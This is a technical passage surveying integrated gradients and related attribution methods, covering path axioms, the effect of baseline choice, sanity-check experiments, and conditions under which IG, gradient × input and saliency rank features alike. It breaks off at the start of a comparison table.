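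For an example of such a path, let F = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Suppose the path first goes once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then takes the straight line to the input. Around the square, x₂'s score increases by 1 as x₂ rises with x₁ = 1, and x₁'s score decreases by 1 as x₁ falls with x₂ = 1. The straight line then adds ½ to each score, so the final scores are −½ for x₁ and 1½ for x₂. They sum to 1 and also satisfy the other three axioms, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising it doesn't lower the output anywhere in the square. Friedman's theorem covers only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and no average of those paths could produce these scores.

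Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output, no feature may receive a negative score. Together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity (b), this axiom leaves only methods that average over one or more paths on which no feature reverses direction, a family that includes IG and Shapley values. The proof adds a steep enough linear function to the network to make its output non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then uses linearity to subtract the added function's contribution. As of 2022, it was still unknown whether the original four axioms restrict attribution to averages over paths if the paths are allowed to double back.

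The argument for the straight line starts with two features that have the same baseline value and input value. If their values differ anywhere along the path, some symmetric function will give them different scores. For the function x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that the score for x₁ is the area under the path and the score for x₂ is the area above it. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives them scores of 1/3 and 2/3, while the straight line gives each 1/2.

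This argument doesn't apply to features with different baseline values or different input values, because symmetry preservation doesn't constrain them. Lerma and Lucas used this gap to construct a path that is straight when the features share both values and curved otherwise. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), the path follows (α², α² + α) and gives scores of about 1.47 and 0.53 for x₁²x₂, instead of IG's 1.33 and 0.67. They call the example artificial and see no reason to use such paths in practice, but the example still disproves the theorem.

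Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap with affine scale invariance, an axiom that requires scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every feature differs from its baseline, changing the units and zero points can move the baseline to (0, …, 0) and the input to (1, …, 1). All the features then have the same baseline value and the same input value, so symmetry requires the path to be straight, and it stays straight after converting back to the original scales. Gradient saliency fails this axiom because its scores depend on the features' units.

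With that addition, IG is the only symmetry-preserving method that uses a single path without reversals. Shapley values also satisfy both axioms, but they average over many paths.

Other sets of axioms lead to IG without assuming a path. One set combines completeness, linearity and Sensitivity (b) with symmetric monotonicity. For two features of the same smooth network, symmetric monotonicity means that if one feature's derivative is at least as large as the other's everywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of displacement must also be at least as large. IG is the only method that satisfies all four axioms for smooth functions, and a version of the result covers ReLU networks.

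Another set of axioms relies on proportionality. If a network's output depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for features of a network. They doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose and recommend IG where the axioms that distinguish it make sense.

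*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of path from the division of credit along it. It proves that, for a fixed path, the integral above is the only way to divide the change in output that satisfies its axioms. But the proof assumes that a feature's score depends only on that feature's own contributions at each point of the path, and that there is another function in which the feature makes the same contributions and every other feature contributes nothing. In that function, the feature must receive the whole change in output, which equals the integral. The result therefore gives little independent support for the formula to anyone who doubts these assumptions, and it doesn't determine which path to use. The theorems that lead to the straight line also take the baseline as given, although changing it can change every score.

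## How displacement and the baseline reorder features

A linear model isolates the effect of displacement because its gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging the gradient along the path changes nothing. For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (1, 2), the gradient is (3, 2), so gradient saliency ranks x₁ first. IG from the baseline (0, 0) multiplies the gradient by displacements of 1 and 2, so the scores are 3 and 4 and x₂ ranks first. From the baseline (0, 1.5), x₂ has a displacement of only 0.5, so the scores are 3 and 1 and x₁ ranks first again.

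The condition for a reversal is simple. Let gᵢ be a feature's slope and dᵢ its displacement, and suppose that |gᵢ| > |gⱼ| > 0, so that feature i ranks ahead of feature j by slope. Multiplying by displacement puts j ahead if |gⱼdⱼ| > |gᵢdᵢ|. When dᵢ is not zero, this is the same as

|dⱼ| / |dᵢ| > |gᵢ| / |gⱼ|

In the example, x₁'s slope is 1.5 times x₂'s. From the baseline (0, 0), x₂'s displacement is twice x₁'s, which is enough to reverse the order. From (0, 1.5), it is only half of x₁'s, so the order stays the same. If x₁'s baseline value stays at 0, the order reverses whenever x₂'s baseline value is below 0.5 or above 3.5. If all the displacements have the same size, no pair of features can reverse.

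In a nonlinear network, the condition applies to gradient saliency and gradient × displacement if gᵢ is the gradient at the input, and to the average gradient and IG if gᵢ is the average gradient.

In a linear model, choosing a suitable baseline can produce any ranking of the features with non-zero weights. Feature i gets a score of sᵢ when its baseline value is xᵢ − sᵢ/wᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight. In the example, the baseline (2/3, −3) gives scores of 1 and 10. The choice is narrower in practice, since a negative baseline would make no sense if x₂ were someone's age, but an IG ranking still means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

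### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues illustrate their distinction between local and global attribution with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are a local attribution. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs only these slopes and should choose the second investment.

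Suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but the total requires $10,000.) These contributions are a global attribution with a zero baseline. They rank the first investment higher because its displacement is 100 times larger, while its slope is only about 9.5 times smaller.

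Ancona and colleagues write that local and global attributions converge only when the model is linear, yet in their own linear example the two rank the investments in opposite orders. In a linear model, each feature's slope is constant, so multiplying it by the feature's displacement from the baseline gives the exact contribution. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want a global attribution from an explanation.

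*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes a similar distinction between sensitivity and attribution. It applied IG to a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions loop chaotically around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables scored low near the centre of the system. Displacements from the average are probably small there, which would lower the scores regardless of the slopes.

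### Features at their baseline value

A feature at its baseline value has zero displacement, so a black baseline gives every black pixel an IG score of zero, however steep its average gradient. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* with a photograph of a killer whale, where IG doesn't highlight the black parts of the animal. Gradient saliency doesn't multiply by displacement, so it could rank a black pixel first.

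Nearly black pixels are also at a disadvantage. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a pixel with a value of 1 outranks a white pixel only if its average gradient is more than 255 times as large.

IG gives no attribution to a feature that equals its baseline value. This is reasonable if the baseline value means that the feature is absent, but a zero may carry information. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's health from measurements including blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but IG with a zero baseline would attribute none of a high-risk prediction to it.

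The same thing can happen inside a network. *LIG* (2026) divides the output of a transformer layer among its input tokens, and one of its baselines is the token whose output it is explaining. That token's own score is then always zero, because the token is identical to its baseline. The method replaces this zero with the token's score from a zero baseline, rescaled to match the scores of the other tokens.

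### Black, blurred and random baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a black baseline image. The table gives the displacement of three kinds of pixel under some of these baselines, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For random noise, it gives the average displacement over many draws.

| Baseline | Black pixel (0) | Mid-grey pixel (0.5) | White pixel (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
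| Black image | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White image | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum distance | −1 | −0.5 or 0.5 | 1 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 0 minus local average | 0.5 minus local average | 1 minus local average |
| Uniform random noise | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the range is farther from its original value. Every displacement is then between 0.5 and 1 in size, so displacement can reverse the ranking of two pixels only if the larger slope is less than twice the smaller. But the baseline image looks like a harsh negative of the original, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains too much information about the input to represent missing information.

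A blurred copy of the input, used as the baseline, removes detail in a way that people recognise as a loss of information. A pixel in a uniform region, such as a clear sky, hardly changes when the image is blurred, so it scores near zero. Edges and fine texture therefore tend to rank higher. A single random image used as the baseline avoids this bias, but some input pixels will match it by chance and score near zero as a result.

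The choice of baseline can greatly change measured performance. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with a measure called DiffID, which is higher when inserting the top-ranked pixels raises the class score quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. With the same network and attribution formula, IG scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

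Tests that remove top-ranked pixels may favour a baseline that resembles the removal method. When Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 images, random noise and training images outperformed most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. They did not conclude that any baseline was best.

### Rules for choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the condition on the output. It finds that a black image doesn't meet this condition in an object detector, where some outputs are box coordinates. It argues that any baseline is acceptable because the scores explain the difference between the input and the baseline. This is consistent with the mathematics, but it leaves users to decide which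 difference they care about.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, are much stricter about the baseline. For a two-class network, they require it to be on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. It should be the boundary point nearest to the input and lie within the range of the training data. Their algorithm searches for boundary points by moving back and forth between examples of the two classes.

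They chose the nearest boundary point partly to make the scores positive. In a linear model, the shortest line from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the gradient, so each feature's displacement is proportional to its weight. Each IG score is then proportional to the weight squared, so displacement does not reorder the features and the ranking matches that of gradient saliency. If the boundary for F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ lies at F = 0.5, the nearest point to (1, 2) is (−0.5, 1), and the IG scores are 4.5 and 2. Choosing the nearest point also makes the ranking depend on the features' units, because changing the units can change which boundary point is nearest.

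Morasso and colleagues tested the rule only on synthetic data. The largest examples were simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 carried information about the class. Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline gave positive scores there, while a randomly chosen baseline gave a mixture of signs. This result confirms the geometry but doesn't establish that the resulting rankings are more accurate.

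For text, the usual baseline replaces each word's embedding with a zero vector. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that this works poorly for large language models, because the path from the baseline to the input passes through inputs unlike anything in their training data. Attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, then dominate the scores.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model trained to fill in masked words. The mask token's embedding is a natural baseline for this model because the token stood in for missing words throughout training. Models trained only to predict the next word have no equivalent. Even with the mask token, most points on the straight line to a word's embedding are mixtures that don't correspond to any token, although the paper describes them as states the model trained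 on.

### Averaging over many baselines

A user who can't justify one baseline can average the IG scores from several. Erion and colleagues proposed an efficient way to do this, called expected gradients, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). They wanted attributions fast enough to use during training, so that they could penalise a network whose attributions lacked properties such as smoothness. The score for feature i is

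E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from a chosen distribution, usually the training data, and over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each sample uses one baseline and one point on its path, so 500 samples require 500 gradients. Running IG with 100 steps from each of 500 baselines would require 50,000.

In a linear model, averaging IG over baselines gives wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the feature's average baseline value. This equals IG from the average baseline, so a feature at its average baseline value scores zero. For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 2), suppose x₂ is 0 in half of the baselines and 4 in the other half. Its IG score is 4 for the first half and −4 for the second, which average to zero. Averaging over uniform noise likewise moves the zero score from black pixels to mid-grey ones.

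This cancellation does not always occur in nonlinear networks. For F = x² at x = 0, baselines of −1 and 1 both give an IG score of −1, so their average, the expected gradients score, is also −1, even though x equals the average baseline.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise centred on the input. The average displacement is then zero for every feature, apart from a small shift where they cut off values outside the valid pixel range. In a linear model without that cut-off, every exact score is zero, and any ranking comes from sampling error. In a nonlinear model, the scores depend on how the output curves near the input.

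According to Sturmfels and colleagues, expected gradients needs more samples than IG with a single baseline to reach the same numerical accuracy. *XU-RS* (2026) used expected gradients to find which words affect a language model's uncertainty about its answers. It took 512 samples from 256 reference prompts for one model, and for another it averaged three runs, each with 1,024 samples and a separate set of 1,024 prompts.

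*FRInGe* (2026) says that expected gradients gives more stable scores in practice, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that the method often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. This may be because training images usually differ from the input in the background as well as the object, so background pixels have large displacements.

### Does the ranking reflect the model or the image?

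Researchers originally multiplied gradients by the input to sharpen saliency maps. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the original image. If displacement dominates the product, the map will look like the image regardless of what the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues raised this concern about IG when they randomised a network's weights layer by layer. IG's rankings by absolute value stayed similar, while the raw gradient changed with the weights. When the researchers kept the signs, rank correlations on the ImageNet network fell in the same way for the gradient, gradient × input and IG.

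In their second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on them, which was possible only by memorising the labels. Accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The raw gradients differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Many IG and gradient × input scores changed sign, but the shape of the input remained clearly visible in the maps, especially for MNIST digits on their black backgrounds.

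To separate displacement from the network entirely, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors instead of gradients. The two products still resembled each other. Their linear model leads to the same conclusion, since random weights turn a saliency map into noise but turn an IG map into a noisy copy of the image. (The paper prints the IG scores for this model as half their correct values, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

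Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed out in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier version of this work, that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so they score zero for any network when the baseline is black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Spearman's rho for a long list is about 3p/(1 + p + p²) if a share p of the features score zero in both lists, the other scores are unrelated, and tied features receive their average rank. With p = 0.8, rho is 0.98.

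Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images and ranked only the pixels that weren't black. The correlation between the absolute scores from the trained and randomised networks dropped sharply once they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same images by unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, so displacement alone accounts for the remaining similarity. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

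This reply explains the result on MNIST, but it also supports the claim that displacement shapes absolute rankings. Photographs have far fewer exactly black pixels, so shared zeros probably explain less of the similarity there. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that IG is trustworthy. *GANMEX*, which proposes a different way to generate baselines, argues that maps survive randomisation because of uniform baselines such as a black image.

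*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examined IG with and without the displacement factor on an image network. It reports that rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there, much like the signed results of Adebayo and colleagues.

Other replies question whether similar maps always indicate a failure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the task. When an image contains a single object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted that object and differed from the random network's maps.

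Sturmfels and colleagues constructed the opposite case by adding scattered noise to MNIST images, with the brightness of the noise encoding the class. A network with over 99% accuracy and an untrained one produced similar expected-gradients maps, even though the noise pixels determined the trained network's predictions. Similar maps are therefore a reason to investigate, and an easy first check is to rank the features by the size of their displacement alone. If that ranking closely matches the one from IG, the network's slopes had little effect on the order.

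## When the two rankings must agree

IG multiplies the average gradient along the path by the displacement, while gradient × displacement uses the gradient at the input, so the two can disagree only if those gradients differ. Even then, their rankings match if every feature's average gradient is the same non-zero multiple of its gradient at the input, because the scores then differ only by that multiple. This holds for linear models, ReLU networks when no unit switches on or off along the path, most models that depend on a single weighted sum of the features, and networks without bias terms when the baseline is zero. A weaker guarantee applies to networks whose gradient changes only slightly along the path.

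Agreement with gradient saliency also depends on the displacements. If the average gradient is a fixed multiple of the gradient g at the input, IG ranks features by |gᵢdᵢ| and saliency ranks them by |gᵢ|. The two rankings match when all displacements have the same size. Apart from ties, they also match when features with larger gradients have displacements at least as large. Otherwise, each pair of features keeps its order unless its displacements meet the reversal condition given earlier.

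Scaling the inputs can make displacements equal in size. Ancona and colleagues scaled MNIST images so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1. With a zero baseline, which is mid-grey on this scale, every fully black or fully white pixel has a displacement of size 1. Gradient × displacement and saliency therefore rank those pixels in the same order for any network, and only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes can change places. In a linear model, the nearest-boundary baseline also preserves saliency's order.

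### Linear models

In a linear model with weights w, IG and gradient × displacement both give feature i the score wᵢdᵢ for any baseline. Saliency gives it |wᵢ|, which is the same for every input.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. Seven features have a weight of zero. The other weights are 399 for body mass index, 291 for a blood serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure, so saliency ranks these three in that order for every patient. IG ranks them in the same order unless a feature with a smaller weight has a large enough displacement to make up the difference. The serum measurement ranks above body mass index when its displacement is more than 1.37 times as large, while blood pressure would need a displacement more than 81 times that of body mass index to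 rank above it.

Ancona and colleagues prove that on a linear model with a zero baseline, three other methods give the same scores as IG and gradient × input: a form of layer-wise relevance propagation; DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network; and occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records how much the output changes. The shared score, wᵢxᵢ, is also the feature's exact Shapley value, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019). The two match because switching on feature i adds wᵢxᵢ to the output regardless of which features are already on.

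This result, their Proposition 4, relies on a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it for a given n if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness. By this proposition, all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

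In other models, Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 can conflict, as they do for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires a score of 1 for each feature, but Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to sum to 1.

The proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has a pair of features that interact in this way. In F = x₁² + x₂², the features don't interact, and IG with a zero baseline gives x₁² and x₂², which satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient × input gives 2x₁² and 2x₂², which doesn't. The example is consistent with the proposition, which concerns all five methods together, but it shows that IG can satisfy the condition on a nonlinear model. The two methods rank the features the same way here, even though their scores differ by a factor of two.

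Since few networks are exactly linear, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to satisfying the property. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the Pearson correlation between each set's summed scores and the change in output from setting its features to zero. They repeated this for values of n from one to about 80% of the features, and averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset.

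One of their networks, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, behaved almost linearly. It used word embeddings and a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU units, and reached 87.3% accuracy. All five methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. IG and DeepLIFT diverged on a recurrent network that reached the same accuracy on the same reviews, so the near-linearity came from the simple network and not from the task alone.

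In an exactly linear model of word embeddings, the gradient at each position in a review doesn't depend on the word there, so saliency would rank the positions the same way in every review. IG and gradient × input scores would both depend on the words.

### Paths inside one linear region

A linear region of a ReLU network is a set of inputs that activate the same units. If the whole path from the baseline to the input lies in one region, the gradient is constant along it, and IG equals gradient × displacement.

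The two-unit network from the discussion of saliency, F = 2 max(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, 0) + max(3x₁ − x₂ − 5.1, 0), meets this condition on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Integrated gradients and gradient × input both score the two features equally there, although saliency ranks x₂ first.

This condition follows from a theorem in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) that a ReLU network's gradient is constant on each stretch of a line between switches. The paper's algorithm finds all the switches on the line, so it can compute IG exactly with one gradient per stretch.

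Their results also suggest that trained image networks rarely meet the condition. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a black baseline. The path from the baseline to an image had on average about 2,583 stretches for the smallest network, 3,579 for the next and 14,065 for the largest. Even so, a numerical sum that averaged the gradients at both ends of each step came within 5% of exact IG with about 92, 92 and 223 gradients, excluding outliers that needed more than 1,000. Either many switches change the gradient only slightly, or their effects largely average out.

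### Models that use one weighted sum

Some nonlinear models first combine the features into a weighted sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and then apply a function h to the result:

F(x) = h(w·x)

Logistic regression has this form, with h as the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a logit z into a probability. If the weighted sum includes a bias, we can treat the bias as part of h.

By the chain rule, the derivative for feature i at any point is h′(w·x) × wᵢ. Moving along the path changes h′ but not w, so every gradient on the path is a multiple of w. The weighted sum itself changes by w·d in total. If w·d is not zero, the average of h′ is the change in h divided by the change in the weighted sum, so

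IGᵢ = wᵢdᵢ × (F(x) − F(x′)) / (w·d)

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues prove this formula in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018). It also follows, without an integral, from axioms in Sundararajan and Najmi's paper. Replacing each feature with uᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) makes F a function of the sum of the uᵢ and moves the baseline to zero. The proportionality axiom then makes the scores proportional to the uᵢ, affine scale invariance makes them the same in the original units, and completeness fixes their total.

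Because every feature shares the same h′, saturation shrinks all the gradients by the same factor. For example, let F be the sigmoid of 3x₁ + 2x₂, with input (1, 2) and baseline (0, 0). Along the path, the logit rises from 0 to 7 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9991.

| | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.0027 | 0.0018 |
| Gradient × displacement | 0.0027 | 0.0036 |
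| Integrated gradients | 0.214 | 0.285 |

The sigmoid's slope is about 275 times smaller at the input than at the baseline, but saliency still ranks the features by weight, and gradient × displacement still gives the same ranking as IG. Saliency's ranking differs from IG's only because saliency leaves out the displacements, as in the linear model with the same weights.

The rankings stop agreeing if the slope is exactly zero. If h is flat above 5, saliency and gradient × displacement are zero for both features at this input, while IG still ranks one above the other. A sigmoid's true slope is never zero, but rounding can have the same effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, so software that computes the slope as p(1 − p) gets a gradient of zero for every feature.

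*Greedy PIG* (2023) contains a related case in which the gradient keeps its direction and shrinks steadily to zero. Each coefficient of a linear regression fitted by least squares is multiplied by a switch between 0 and 1, and F is minus the squared error. When every switch equals α, the gradient with respect to the switches is 1 − α times its value at 0, so its average over the path from 0 to 1 is half the starting gradient. (The paper's printed formula omits the half and multiplies by the coefficients a second time.) Every displacement is 1, so saliency ranks the switches exactly as IG does at any point on the path before the end, but at the end, where saliency is normally computed, every gradient is zero.

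A function h that rises and then falls creates two other exceptions. If F(x) equals F(x′), every IG score is zero even though the gradient at the input may not be. The average slope and the slope at the input can also have opposite signs. For h(z) = 3z − z², as z goes from 0 to 2, the average slope is 1 but the slope at the input is −1. IG and gradient × displacement then rank features the same way by absolute value but in reverse order by signed value.

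The condition doesn't generally extend to a softmax probability with three or more classes, even if every logit is linear, because the gradient's direction can change along the path.

When all the gradients on the path are multiples of one vector, approximating IG with very few steps can give the wrong scores but still rank the features correctly, as long as the sampled slopes don't cancel. In other networks, the ranking can also be wrong. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur used enough steps for the scores to sum to approximately the correct total, but still found mean errors of 24% to 45% relative to exact IG.

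### Networks without biases

A network is homogeneous of degree k if F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every positive α. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that IG with a zero baseline then needs only one gradient, for k of at least 1. Differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to xᵢ gives

α × ∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) = αᵏ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The path from a zero baseline passes through exactly these points, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k. Therefore

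IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x) / k

The function x₁²x₂ has degree 3, which is why its IG scores in the earlier example were exactly a third of its gradient × input scores.

A ReLU network without biases has degree 1. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies the sum inside every first-layer unit by that number, so no sum changes sign and no unit switches on or off. The first layer's outputs grow by the same factor, so the same holds in each later layer. The path from zero to the input therefore stays in one linear region, apart from its starting point. Hesse and colleagues show that a network still has degree 1 if it uses leaky ReLUs, convolutions, skip connections, or average or max pooling.

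The baseline must be zero in the values the network receives, after any preprocessing. Many image networks take pixel values with the average colour subtracted, so an input of zero represents the average colour and a black baseline would not meet the condition.

Biases in the hidden layers can make the gradient at αx vary with α, because they don't grow with the input. The sum inside a first-layer unit is α(w·x) + b, so the unit may be off for small α and on for large α. A bias added directly to the output doesn't affect the gradient.

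The two-unit network has biases of 1 and −5.1. At (2.2, 1.4) both units are on, but with a zero baseline the second unit switches on only in the last 2% of the path. Removing the biases keeps it on all the way:

| | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, with or without biases | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gradient × input, with or without biases | 11 | 4.2 | 15.2 |
| IG with biases | 4.53 | 5.57 | 10.1 |
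| IG without biases | 11 | 4.2 | 15.2 |

With biases, IG ranks x₂ first and the other two methods rank x₁ first. Without them, all three rank x₁ first.

An identity for ReLU networks explains why the totals differ. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), crediting earlier work by Srinivas and Fleuret, states that the output equals the sum of the gradient × input scores plus each bias times the output's derivative with respect to that bias. In the two-unit network at (2.2, 1.4), the biases contribute 2 × 1 − 5.1 = −3.1, and 15.2 − 3.1 gives the output, 12.1. The IG scores sum to 10.1, which is the output minus its value of 2 at the zero baseline. The two totals match only when the biases contribute as much at the input as at the baseline.

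On bias-free ReLU networks, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline and the form of layer-wise relevance propagation that Ancona and colleagues studied also give the same scores as gradient × input. Agreement among these methods on such a network is therefore not independent evidence for the ranking.

### Removing biases from trained networks

Hesse and colleagues wanted to use IG during training, but computing hundreds of gradients per image would be too slow. They trained three well-known image networks on ImageNet, each with and without biases, and compared gradient × input with IG from a zero baseline. For each feature, they divided the absolute difference between the two scores by the absolute IG score, then averaged the results over all features and images. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

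| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from IG, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference from IG, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Top-5 accuracy, with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-5 accuracy, without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |

Without biases, the two attributions are nearly identical, as expected from the proof. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to the numerical approximation of IG. Ordinary step-size error is an unlikely cause, because the gradient is constant along the path except at zero. The cause may be rounding, or the gradient that software returns at the zero input.

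The differences of 79% to 98% in the networks with biases show that the scores are far apart, but not how similarly the two methods rank the pixels. If gradient × input were exactly twice IG for every pixel, the difference would be 100% and the rankings would be identical. An attribution that gave every pixel a score of zero would also differ from IG by 100%, but it would not rank any pixel above another.

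Removing biases reduced accuracy by 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. It had almost no effect on a small network that predicted ten-year survival from medical data. But a network without biases always outputs zero for a zero input, which may be unsuitable for some tasks. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking the effect on each model first. Removing biases also means training a different network, so the agreement doesn't show how to explain the original.

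Homogeneity is easy to test on an existing network. If the degree is 1, multiplying the input by 0.3 should multiply each logit by 0.3. This scaling keeps the classes in the same order, which is why lowering the contrast of the images did not change the accuracy of the bias-free AlexNet. The same reduction in contrast made the ordinary AlexNet much less accurate.

### When the gradient changes only a little

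Small changes in the gradient can't reverse a large gap between two features. How large the gap must be follows directly from the IG formula. Suppose that the derivative for feature i changes by at most Lᵢ per unit of distance along the path, and let ‖d‖ be the length of the path. The point a fraction α of the way along lies at a distance of (1 − α)‖d‖ from the input, so

|∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + αd) − gᵢ| ≤ Lᵢ(1 − α)‖d‖

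The average of 1 − α between 0 and 1 is ½. The average gradient therefore differs from gᵢ by at most Lᵢ‖d‖/2.

Now suppose that gradient × displacement ranks feature i ahead of feature j. In the worst case, the average gradient is smaller than gᵢ by the full bound for feature i, and larger than gⱼ by the full bound for feature j. IG must still rank i first if

|gᵢdᵢ| − |gⱼdⱼ| > (Lᵢ|dᵢ| + Lⱼ|dⱼ|) × ‖d‖/2

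For saliency, suppose that feature i has the larger gradient and a non-zero displacement at least as large as feature j's. IG must then rank i first if

|gᵢ| − |gⱼ| > (Lᵢ + Lⱼ) × ‖d‖/2

Let F = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient is (3, 1) at the baseline and (3.5, 1.5) at the input. Each component rises by 0.5 over a path of length 1.41, so L is about 0.35 for both, and each component of the average gradient can differ from its value at the input by at most 0.25. The two components at the input differ by 2, well above the required 0.5, so all three methods must rank x₁ first. The average gradient is (3.25, 1.25), which differs from the gradient at the input by exactly 0.25 in each component.

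The guarantee is weak for images because the path is long. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each one moves by 0.5, the path is about 194 long. For two features with the same L, the gap must exceed 194L, which is the most that either derivative could change along the path. Finding a valid L for a large network is also difficult, and sampling gradients along the path can only estimate it.

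In a ReLU network the gradient jumps, so no finite L applies on a path that crosses a jump. But if the derivative for feature i equals its final value on part of the path, and differs from it by at most Jᵢ on the remaining fraction s, then its average over the path differs from the final value by at most sJᵢ. This bound replaces Lᵢ‖d‖/2 in the inequalities. For the two-unit network at (2.2, 1.4), s is about 0.98, and J is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Gradient × displacement separates the features by 6.8, but a gap of more than 7.8 is needed to guarantee the same order, and IG reverses the order.

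Choosing a baseline close to the input shortens the path, but this may not be enough to make the rankings agree. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the line from an image to a slightly altered copy that the network misclassified. The gradients in the linear regions along this line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. This direction is unusually unfavourable because it tended to cross more linear regions than a random one. In networks trained to resist such alterations, the line crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input, so the rankings may be more likely to agree.

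### The conditions compared

These conditions are sufficient, but the rankings can also agree when none of them holds. In the table, "suitable displacements" are equal in size or preserve the order of the gradients.

| Condition | Average gradient | Same ranking as gradient × displacement? | Same ranking as saliency? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
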